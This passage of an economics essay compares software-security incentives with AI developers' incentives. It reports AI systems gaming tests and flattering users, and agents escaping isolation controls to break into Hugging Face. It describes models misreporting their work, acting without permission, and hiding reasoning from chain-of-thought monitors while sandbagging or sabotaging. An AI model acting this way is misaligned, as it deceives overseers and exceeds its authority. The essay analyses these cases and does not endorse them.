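*Patching the Cloud* (2015) extends the model to vendors that run their software themselves and provide it over the internet. These vendors bear more of the cost of defects, yet in the model they do best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller share of them. The number of defects left after patching can still be lower than is efficient for society. So in these models, making a vendor pay more for defects does not necessarily delay the release or reduce the number of defects.

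### How much security is worth buying

Even a firm that bore the whole cost of its break-ins would not pay to prevent all of them. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much such a firm should spend. In their model, *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. *L* is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attacks, so the firm's expected loss is *vL*. If the firm spends *z* dollars, the probability that an attack succeeds falls to *S(z, v)*. The firm chooses *z* to maximise the loss it avoids minus the money it spends:

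(v − S(z, v))L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security reduces the risk by less than the dollar before. A firm should therefore keep spending until the next dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss.

The calculation is easiest when each dollar removes the same fraction, *k*, of whatever risk remains, so that S = v·e^(−kz). The best amount to spend is then ln(kvL)/k. If *x* stands for kvL, this amount is a share ln(x)/x of the expected loss. The share is largest, at 1/e or about 37%, when *x* equals e, about 2.72. If *x* is less than 1, the firm should spend nothing, because even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss.

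Gordon and Loeb proved the same 37% ceiling for two broad classes of the function *S*, and in most cases the best amount to spend was well below it. They also found that a firm may do best not to spend money protecting its most vulnerable information, because doing so can cost too much. So a firm that knowingly leaves an old system unrepaired might be making a sensible choice.

The result assumes that the firm faces a single threat, makes one decision, cannot affect how often people attack, and cares only about average losses. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses. The ceiling also depends on how spending reduces risk. If a $900,000 system would eliminate a $1 million expected loss, but a half-built one would be useless, the firm should spend 90% of the expected loss. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006) drew attention to a paper by Jan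 Willemson that challenged the 37% figure.

Suppose a firm's break-ins have an expected cost of $5 million, of which the firm bears $1 million and its customers and others bear $4 million. Under the ceiling, a firm that counts only its own losses should spend at most about $370,000. The table shows what happens if each dollar reduces risk at the rate that leads the firm to spend exactly that much.

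| | Firm counts only its own loss | Firm counts everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on security | $368,000 | $960,000 |
| Remaining expected loss to the firm | $368,000 | $74,000 |
| Remaining expected loss to others | $1,472,000 | $294,000 |
| Total cost | about $2.2 million | about $1.3 million |

Spending another $592,000 would reduce the total cost by about $880,000. But the firm itself would save only $294,000, so it has no commercial reason to spend the money.

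Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) put a limit on this shortfall in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. Counting other people's losses raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of those losses, or about $1.5 million here. Even a firm that counted everyone's losses would leave some risk in place, so vulnerabilities alone do not show that a market has failed.

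### Whether markets punish insecurity

If investors expect security breaches to be expensive, a company's share price should fall when a breach becomes public. Katherine Campbell and colleagues (2003), in *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches*, found only limited evidence of a general fall. Prices dropped significantly when intruders had reached confidential data, but not after other breaches. After attackers took down eBay's website in 2000, the company's chief executive estimated that it had lost at most $50,000 in revenue.

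Those companies mostly used software, while Telang and Wattal (2007), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, studied the companies that made it. A vendor's shares fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a vulnerability in its product, and by more if no patch was ready. For a company worth $100 billion, that is $600 million, which would pay for a lot of testing. Vendors therefore bear some of the cost of their flaws. But the fall in share price reflects only what investors expect the vendor to lose, and its customers may be losing much more.

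Publicity also affects how quickly vendors repair flaws. In the early 2000s, researchers argued over whether to publish the vulnerabilities they found. The security researcher Eric Rescorla thought that removing one bug might make little difference, since an attacker could find another. Ashish Arora and others replied with empirical studies, which Anderson's chapter summarises. They found that public disclosure made vendors fix bugs faster, and that although attacks rose at first, reported vulnerabilities declined over time. One of these studies, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), estimated that disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

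Competition also affects how quickly vendors patch. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied flaws shared by several vendors' products. The number of other vendors with the same flaw affected how long a vendor took to patch it, even when those vendors sold to different markets. Technical difficulty alone would not explain these results. Vendors could evidently have patched many flaws sooner, and they patched faster when delay became embarrassing.

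### The case that buyers get what they pay for

Hahn and Layne-Farrar doubted that the market was failing as badly as most writers on the subject believed. Businesses were already spending heavily on security. In one 2002 survey, large organisations spent about 5% of their computing budgets on it, and small ones spent 20%, an average of $132,000 a year. Vendors were responding to this demand. Microsoft halted development for two months in 2002 to work on security, which cost it an estimated $200 million in lost productivity that it presumably expected to earn back.

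They also questioned how large the losses were. The *Los Angeles Times* estimated the damage from the 1988 worm at $97 million, but the court that tried the worm's author put it at $150,000. When an online bookshop goes down for an hour, many customers come back later or buy the same book elsewhere, so the economy as a whole loses almost no sales, though the bookshop may lose some.

Failing to install patches could be rational too. Researchers catalogued about 5,500 vulnerabilities in 2002. If 5% of them affected a particular company, and each of those took 15 minutes to read about and an hour to patch, one administrator would need about 43 working days to handle them, so a sensible company might fix only the serious ones.

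Hahn and Layne-Farrar considered externalities a modest problem because careful people could protect themselves. In their example, a user with a firewall and up-to-date antivirus software would probably be safe even if a careless neighbour caught a virus. This argument is less convincing for unreported flaws, because the user has no patch to install. Caution also doesn't protect people whose records are on a careless company's computers, as Hahn and Layne-Farrar acknowledged. They also thought consumers and small businesses struggled to judge security.

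The Orange Book is probably the best evidence for their view. But buyers can get the security they are willing to pay for and still get too little, because what they will pay depends on their own losses. In the example of the $5 million loss, a firm that spends $368,000 gets the security it wants.

This disagreement matters less for a forecast, because functionality comes first whether buyers are misinformed, don't care about other people's losses, or prefer features to safety. It matters more to anyone hoping to shorten the security lag, because better labels would help misinformed buyers but would not have persuaded the agencies that turned down secure systems.

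### Liability law in Europe and America

Schneier wanted to let users sue software makers for defects, so that the companies best able to fix the problem would pay for it. He did not want vendors to bear the whole cost, because the attacker and the network's owner are also responsible. *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2015) gives another reason to share liability. In Lam's model, a vendor that is liable for all damage spends too little on deterring attacks and too much on limiting damage afterwards. A minimum security standard combined with partial liability can be efficient.

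The European Union has now adopted both a standard and a form of liability. It began with a 2019 directive on the sale of goods. Since January 2022, according to Anderson's chapter, that directive has required firms that sell goods with digital components to maintain the software for at least two years, or longer if customers would reasonably expect it.

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets the standard for most software and connected devices that companies sell in the EU. Manufacturers must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and must normally provide security updates for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

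The liability comes from the new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. A missing security update can count as a defect, and the maker cannot use licence terms to exclude liability.

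The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, and only individuals can claim. A business that loses a week's sales because of a flaw in its database gets no compensation. Much of the external cost of insecure software will therefore stay with the people and businesses that already bear it.

The United States has no comparable law. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed making software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, but Congress has not passed such a law. For a time the federal government instead required its own software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew that general requirement and left each agency to decide what assurance it needs. Other American buyers depend mainly on their contracts, but the standard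 licence for off-the-shelf software disclaims most liability.

If incentives are an important cause of the security lag, the lag should shrink for products under the European rules. But comparing Europe with America may not be a clean test, because most large vendors sell the same program in both places. When a company fixes a flaw to satisfy a European regulator, its American customers will usually get the fix too.

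## Whether AI developers face the same incentives

Customers already want one part of alignment, which is for a model to do what they ask, and they soon learn whether it does. A programmer who asks for a change to one file and gets changes to six can complain or try a rival's model. Customers were seldom in this position with security, because they rarely know how secure a piece of software is. Market pressure should therefore improve this part of alignment much more than the rest.

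### Visible and hidden misalignment

*Visible misalignment* is misbehaviour that customers notice in ordinary use, such as ignoring instructions or cheating on assigned work. *Hidden misalignment* is misbehaviour they cannot see, because it is rare or the model behaves well whenever someone tests it.

Developers have commercial reasons to fix alignment failures that users can see. In February 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes got a program through its tests by writing special code for those tests instead of solving the problem. Anthropic knew about this before the release, and programmers complained about it. Three months later, in *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), Anthropic advertised that its new models were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take shortcuts on tasks susceptible to them.

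The same techniques often make a model both safer and more useful, and companies already pay for usefulness. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) therefore argue that a government or charity that funds such work may only replace money a company would have spent anyway. They conclude that it would do better to fund work that reduces large risks without making a model much more useful, because companies are more likely to neglect it.

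The two effects occurred separately during the training of GPT-4. According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible, and only afterwards to be harmless. An outside tester who used the version in between found that it tried to satisfy any request. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. OpenAI apparently never planned to sell that version, but customers with ordinary requests would have had little reason to complain about it.

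Rare failures are harder for customers to notice. Suppose a model deletes someone's records without permission once in every ten million tasks. A customer who gives it 10,000 tasks has about a one in a thousand chance of seeing this happen. Across a billion tasks from all customers, it will happen about 100 times. The developer may therefore know about the failure even though almost no customer has seen it. This is a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell which product is better, so a rival that spent an extra year removing the failure would struggle to charge more for its model.

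If a model behaves well only when tested, its developer may know no more than the buyer, whereas the car owners in Akerlof's example knew which cars were defective. An AI developer has to pay to find out, and the answer may force it to delay a product that customers were willing to buy. Like the British banks that could blame their customers, it has little commercial reason to investigate.

Customers may also like a defect. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway because the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. It withdrew the update within days.

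Better information can reveal some hidden misalignment. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing how often each company's models cheat in its tests, which gives buyers something like a vehicle-history report. *Security Mindset* suggested paying bounties to insiders who reveal risky behaviour at AI companies. Neither measure helps much when a model can recognise that it is being tested, unless an insider already knows about the problem.

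Partly reducing a risk can even leave society worse off, because a system may become safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley". For example, suppose release would earn the developer $1 billion and be worth another $1 billion to customers, but a serious failure would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. The developer gains from release if the chance of failure is below 20% (1/5), but society gains only if it is below 4% (2/50).

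| Chance of failure | Developer's expected gain from release | Society's expected gain from release | Does the developer release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$0.5 billion | −$13 billion | No |
| 10% | $0.5 billion | −$3 billion | Yes |
| 3% | $0.85 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes |

If alignment work lowers the chance from 30% to 10%, the developer releases a product it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, and society loses $3 billion on average. Lowering the chance further, to 3%, would be worth $3.5 billion to society but only $350 million to the developer. If that further work costs more than $350 million, a developer that counts only its own gains will stop at 10%.

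### Whether developers ship first

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is an unusually detailed test of whether AI developers release first and fix later. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

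OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, Fortune (2026) reported. The company then stopped training new models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and its next model, GPT-6 Astra, came out weeks late. In August it also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

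OpenAI paused while it was still competing with other developers, which a company that always put shipping first would not have done. Microsoft had already won its market when it stopped work on Windows features in 2002. But both companies stopped after a public embarrassment, so neither pause is good evidence that a company will hold back a product that has not yet hurt anyone.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because no customer had used the model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the model's planned October release. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a new model over safety concerns. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest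 about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

The improvement and one of the faults may have had the same source. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less lazy but did not stay within its authorisation well enough. An agent that gives up less easily is more useful to a customer, but it may also be more likely to work around restrictions that were put there on purpose.

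Shelving the model was unusual for OpenAI, which had launched GPT-6 Astra and two more GPT-6 models that same month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) described that pace as breakneck. But the delay was short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*), and it cheated less often than any rival in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, attributes slower releases to the company's stricter requirements. If the slowdown is only weeks, it is much smaller than the extra years that MIRI's fictional security expert thought a careful project would need.

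Customers would probably have noticed both of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults. An agent that sends an email without permission annoys the account's owner. False reports of finished work are harder to catch, but people discover many of them when they rely on the work. Commercial caution might therefore explain the decision without any special concern about hidden misalignment.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released 25 days earlier, had a defect that customers were unlikely to notice. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, disclosed that Astra had more control over this reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately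 do badly on tests without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

In other respects Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described a general pattern in which models may be getting safer but harder to monitor. The two trends are hard to separate because a model that reveals less in its reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. OpenAI had other evidence of improvement, including tests of whether the model respected security boundaries.

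Within one month, OpenAI shelved a model for faults customers would notice and released Astra with a fault they would not notice. The division between visible and hidden misalignment predicts this, but two decisions by one company are a small sample. The faults also differed in seriousness. OpenAI had found Astra's evasion largely by instructing it to evade, and considered the model less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. OpenAI also spent money on the hidden problem by monitoring all outside use of Astra that involved tools, at what it called a significant computing cost, though presumably few customers had asked for this.

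One reason for that spending is that AI developers use their own models heavily. When OpenAI's agents broke out in July, OpenAI suffered some of the damage. A company that lets its models write code and run experiments on its own network has a selfish interest in whether they are trustworthy, and that interest grows as it gives them more work.

### What developers spend on alignment

Spending would show how seriously companies take hidden misalignment, but the usual figures count different things, and none is a developer's alignment budget.

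In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superhuman AI. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, the same proportion as in the 2023 promise. That is a lot of computing for something customers do not see. But it is used to watch existing models, which does not make them better aligned, whereas that promise was for research into how to align future ones.

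The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) that about 2% of AI research articles concerned safety. Its definition of safety was much broader than alignment, so the share concerning alignment was smaller. But companies also do a lot of alignment work that they never publish.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety, and about 500 more on policy and other non-technical work. OpenAI alone had several thousand employees at the time, though many of them worked in sales and other jobs unrelated to capabilities.

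The counts of articles and staff predate the events of summer 2026 and may be well out of date. They probably also omit much of the work on visible misalignment, because a company that trains its model to follow instructions better may call that product development. A small share also doesn't prove neglect, because in Gordon and Loeb's model of security spending, a firm can be right to spend far less than it stands to lose. The broken promise of 2023 is stronger evidence than any of the percentages, because OpenAI had made its own judgment of how much the work needed and then, according to Kahn, did not provide it.

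### A few companies in a race

Thousands of companies sell software, but only a handful build the most advanced AI models, so an agreement among them to slow down is at least imaginable. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September 2026 that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult.

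The difficulty had appeared a month earlier, when OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, also said that OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and say publicly what it was doing. Such a clause lets the least careful competitor influence other companies' standards.

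Some features of the AI market make delaying a release less costly than it was for software vendors in the 1990s. Many business customers can switch between AI models more easily than they could replace an operating system, so a company that releases a model a month late has a better chance of winning its customers back. Computing power is also scarce. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra had strained its capacity. A company that is already turning customers away loses fewer sales by delaying its next model.

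AI developers also face a danger that software vendors did not. A vendor usually survives its customers' break-ins, but the maker of an AI that caused a global catastrophe would suffer along with everyone else. This ought to make it very careful. Competition weakens the incentive, because each company controls only part of the risk. Suppose a company's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 5% if every developer presses ahead, at 4% if they alone stop, and at 1% if all of them stop. By stopping alone, the company would give up its competitive position to reduce the risk by one percentage point, whereas an agreement under which every developer stopped would reduce it by four. Leaders who consider themselves more careful than their rivals may even believe that stopping alone would increase the danger.

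Limited liability matters more for smaller disasters. If an AI system did $10 trillion of damage and the company that made it was worth $1 trillion, the shareholders would bear at most a tenth of the loss.

With so few companies, much depends on a few executives. elspood observed that leadership support best predicted the number of security defects. This observation came from one consultant's experience rather than a dataset, and well-led companies probably differ in other ways too. But elspood described specific kinds of support, such as an employer's threat to dismiss any developer who closed a security defect without fixing it. Bonuses for leaders who kept defect rates low and repairs fast also helped. A chief executive who merely declared support at company meetings achieved much less. By that standard, Altman's remarks about a pause count for little, while shelving GPT-6.1 Astra counts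 for more because the company gave up a product.

### Liability and proposed laws

A law that bound every developer would remove the disadvantage of slowing down alone, and OpenAI has asked for something similar. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a company post that called for limits developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards worked. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, an area in which GPT-6 Astra had got worse. The proposal left open where the threshold would be and how a developer would pass. Companies often favour rules that suit them, but a company that wanted to slow down and feared losing ground would also make this request.

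Existing rules mostly require developers to disclose information. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. OpenAI has published a framework explaining how it meets this law and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. As passed in 2025, the California law set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which is trivial for these companies. Disclosure can help with the lemons problem, but it does not make a developer pay for harm to others.

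The federal government has also intervened more informally. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving each customer's access. The administration was concerned about security rather than alignment.

A court is now considering liability for misaligned behaviour. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The case has an identifiable victim, a clear culprit and a defendant that can pay. Many harms from hidden misalignment would have none of these, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no court to hear the claim. elspood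 doubted that liability would work for software and was even less optimistic about applying it to research on general AI.

Liability that depends on whether harm was foreseeable could also discourage developers from looking for hidden faults. A company that tests thoroughly and publishes the results, as OpenAI did with Astra's evasion of monitors, gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew about the faults. A law could avoid this by holding developers responsible whether or not they foresaw the harm, or by requiring the tests.

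*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three major proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
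| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

All three would let the government learn about faults that customers cannot see, if its evaluators can find them. Only the SAFE AI Act would also charge developers for harm to outsiders and let the government restrain the race directly. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three months.

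## Why testing effort does not buy security

Government evaluators inside an AI company could report only the faults they found. Software companies have employed testers for decades, and flaws have still got past them. Bad incentives explain part of this, but Anderson gave a second explanation in his 2001 paper that would hold even if everyone tried their hardest.

### Any flaw against one flaw

Anderson imagined two men looking for flaws in Windows 2000. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers in Belfast. To stop him, Brian has to find the same flaw first. Paddy has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which give him 10,000,000 hours a year.

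Suppose a product has *N* flaws, and a tester comes across any particular one at an average rate of λ per hour. After *t* hours, the chance that he has still missed it is e^(−λt). So he has found that flaw with probability

1 − e^(−λt)

and has found about N(1 − e^(−λt)) flaws in all. When λt is small, 1 − e^(−λt) is almost the same as λt, which makes most of the sums easy.

Anderson imagines that Windows has 1,000,000 flaws, each of which would take an average of 1,000,000,000 hours of testing to find. Paddy, an attacker, tests for 1,000 hours. He has a one-in-a-million chance of finding any particular flaw, so he finds about one. Brian, a defender, tests for 10,000,000 hours. He has a 1% chance of finding any particular flaw, so he finds about 10,000, but there is still a 99% chance that he has missed the one Paddy found.

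In the published paper, Brian finds 100,000 flaws and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but that would take 100,000,000 hours of testing, so one of the numbers is presumably a slip. The paper also says that Brian will find Paddy's flaw after ten years. With the hours stated, he would have only about a 10% chance of finding it by then, and Paddy would have found nine more.

The table shows how much testing Brian needs for a given chance of having found the flaw that took Paddy 1,000 hours.

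| Chance that Brian has found Paddy's flaw | Hours of testing Brian needs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million |
| 10% | 105 million |
| 50% | 693 million |
| 90% | 2.3 billion |
| 99% | 4.6 billion |

Paddy has the advantage because he can use any flaw, while Brian has to find the one Paddy has. Doubling Paddy's hours finds him two flaws instead of one, while doubling Brian's raises his chance of knowing about Paddy's first flaw from 1% to 2%.

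The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find, that the two men search independently, and that Brian finds no more flaws per hour than Paddy. It also assumes that Brian's repairs reach the army's computers at once and introduce no new flaws. Some of these assumptions favour Paddy. For example, having the source code ought to make Brian faster. The assumption about repairs favours Brian, because repairs are often installed late. Slammer infected machines whose owners had not installed a patch that was already available.

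Anderson considered three ways to avoid this conclusion. The first is that only 1% of the flaws might matter for security. Paddy would then need 100 volunteers, or a grey market for swapping discoveries with other subversives, but his side would still need far fewer hours than Brian's.

A single repair might also remove many flaws. If half of them were buffer overflows of one type, a new compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) might eliminate that entire half. A structural fix like this works even on flaws that nobody has found.

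The last remedy is to make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find every flaw in it, which was the idea behind the security kernel of 1972. Suppose that this part is a thousandth of the program and contains 1,000 flaws, and that both men search only there. Each hour of testing is now 1,000 times as likely to find a given flaw. Brian's chance of missing a given flaw is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so he has probably found all 1,000. Paddy still finds about one, but Brian has almost certainly repaired it. Anderson doubted that vendors would build such systems soon, because a minimal core makes applications harder to write and vendors need developers to write for their platforms.

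### When some flaws are easier to find

Some flaws are easier to find than others. Testers find the easy ones first, so a program improves quickly and then slowly. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) derived that the failure rate of a large system after *t* hours of testing falls only as k/t, where *k* is a constant that depends on the program's initial quality and on how widely the testers search. An earlier study of IBM's mainframe operating systems had measured much the same pattern.

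Under this rule, the average time between failures is t/k. Engineers who want a program to run for 10,000 hours between failures must test it for at least 10,000 hours, and usually longer. Halving the failure rate takes as much new testing as all the testing before it.

Brian does better here than in the first calculation. If *k* is 10,000, his ten million hours leave a program that fails about once in 1,000 hours of testing, so Paddy can still expect to find one flaw a year. But doubling Brian's effort would halve the number Paddy can expect to find, whereas with equally hard flaws it would have reduced it by only about 1%. The rate of new reports about OpenBSD's original code roughly halved in seven and a half years, which suggests that testing can make a real difference. However, Brian has to do 1,000 times as much testing to make Paddy's search 1,000 times longer.

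The rule also applies only to a newcomer who tests much as Brian did. Brady and colleagues observed that when a debugging team passes a program to another tester, the new tester often finds important bugs quickly. They also proved a version of Murphy's law in which testing removes the smallest number of flaws consistent with the program passing its tests, so flaws outside the testers' focus remain. An attacker can do better than an ordinary newcomer because he can deliberately look where the testers did not.

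According to MIRI's second dialogue, commercial testing focuses on bugs that trouble a significant fraction of users. Companies fix those bugs and then ship the product, often behind schedule. Security holes that appear only when someone searches for them remain. The dialogue calls this approach reasonable for a program that handles no money or valuable data and cannot hurt anyone.

### Removing assumptions

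Brian removes flaws one at a time. Coral, the security professional in MIRI's dialogues, calls a similar approach to design *ordinary paranoia*. A programmer imagines an attack and blocks it, then imagines another. She contrasts this with the full *security mindset*, which means looking for assumptions the system could do without.

Her main example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that an intruder will read the file, so he encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk, which means the intruder has to steal both. By the same reasoning, seven keys in seven hiding places should be safer still.

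If an intruder had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each key, he would find all seven only once in ten million attempts. But an intruder who finds a way to read the whole disk gets every key at once. If one attempt in a hundred achieves this, the file is exposed at least that often, however many keys there are. Each hiding place also needs its own code, which may contain a flaw that lets the intruder in.

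Someone with the security mindset notices that the scheme assumes nobody can read the disk, and looks for a design that works even if somebody can. The usual solution is to store only a *hash* of each password, the result of a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer repeats the calculation on what he types and compares the result with the stored hash. An intruder who steals the file still can't log in unless he guesses a weak password.

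In Anderson's terms, blocking one attack removes one of a million flaws. But hashing the passwords makes every flaw that exposes the password file much less useful to an attacker, including flaws that neither Paddy nor Brian has found.

An ordinary paranoid may treat a crash as minor until someone shows that an attacker could use it to steal data, while Coral takes it as proof that some of her beliefs about the program are wrong. She says OpenBSD's developers treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole. She estimates that OpenBSD does less than a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, does, because its developers could not review that much code so carefully.

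Yudkowsky interrupts the dialogue to apply the idea to AI. Someone had told him that an AI was unlikely to improve itself dangerously fast while running overnight. He replied that a safe design should not depend on that guess. The system should measure its own improvement and pause once it has improved by a set amount, until a programmer has checked what happened. It should also use only methods that its operators have approved, instead of just avoiding those they have forbidden.

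This removes an assumption about speed but still assumes, among other things, that the measurement is accurate and that the AI does not tamper with it. Yudkowsky accepts that the system might fail for another reason and considers that a better problem to have. Removing assumptions is harder for an AI developer than for a programmer who hashes passwords, even with the right habit of mind, because the programmer can rely on a calculation that cryptographers have studied for decades, while the AI developer has no component that experts trust nearly as much.

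The distinction itself is open to question. Amber, the philanthropist Coral is talking to, suspects that hashing is just a cleverer way to parry an attack, and Coral concedes that such categories are often fuzzy. The dialogue's only evidence of how rare the deeper skill is comes from its author's impression. The password example is convincing without the claim that the skill is rare, because the seventh key plainly adds little.

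### What a passed test proves

A programmer who has blocked every attack he can imagine and removed every assumption he can find still does not know whether his system is secure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that no observation could show that it is. A successful break-in shows that a system was insecure, but a system that has gone years without one may still be broken into.

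Security experts mostly accept this. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, concluded from it that nobody can refute a claim that some precaution is *necessary*. Suppose an expert says that every secure password has at least eight characters. To refute this, someone would have to show that a shorter password is secure, which no observation can do. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but the expert can always reply that the trouble is still to come.

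Precautions therefore accumulate, since a new attack justifies adding a rule but a period without attacks, however long, never justifies dropping one. This can produce absurd demands, such as the expert advice to use a different password for every account. For 100 accounts with random passwords of moderate strength, following that advice means memorising as much information as the first 1,362 decimal places of pi.

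Some claims are still testable, such as a company's claim that a defence is sufficient, which one successful attack would disprove. Researchers can also compare people who take a precaution with people who don't, provided they say in advance when the precaution should make a difference. For an attack that hits one user in a million each year, they would have to follow millions of users for several years. Even then, finding no difference might not count against a backup measure, because a backup, like a lifeboat, helps only after something else has failed.

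In Herley's view, mathematical proof does not avoid the difficulty, because every proof of security starts from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. An attacker can expose a wrong assumption by doing something the proof treated as impossible. But nobody will ever discover that a proof assumed an ability attackers lack, even though that mistake may lead people to take needless precautions.

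### The record on adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make an AI system get it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed a photograph of a tabby cat that a leading image classifier had labelled correctly with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change to the photograph, the classifier labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence.

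The problem looked fundamental and unusually easy to test, even though, as Carlini said, nobody stands to gain from making a classifier label a cat as guacamole. Human experts had to search ordinary software for flaws one by one, though AI models have since begun to do some of that work. For image classifiers, a standard calculation could find failures automatically, which gave defenders an easy way to find as many flaws as they wanted. Brian had no such method.

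Even so, other researchers quickly showed most of the proposed defences to be incorrect, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). In his talk, Carlini gave a later example from a leading computer security conference. The defended classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary images, but 100% accurate on a sample of images when its inventors attacked it. This should have worried them, because an attack is supposed to cause mistakes. When Carlini changed one character in their test, accuracy fell to 5%.

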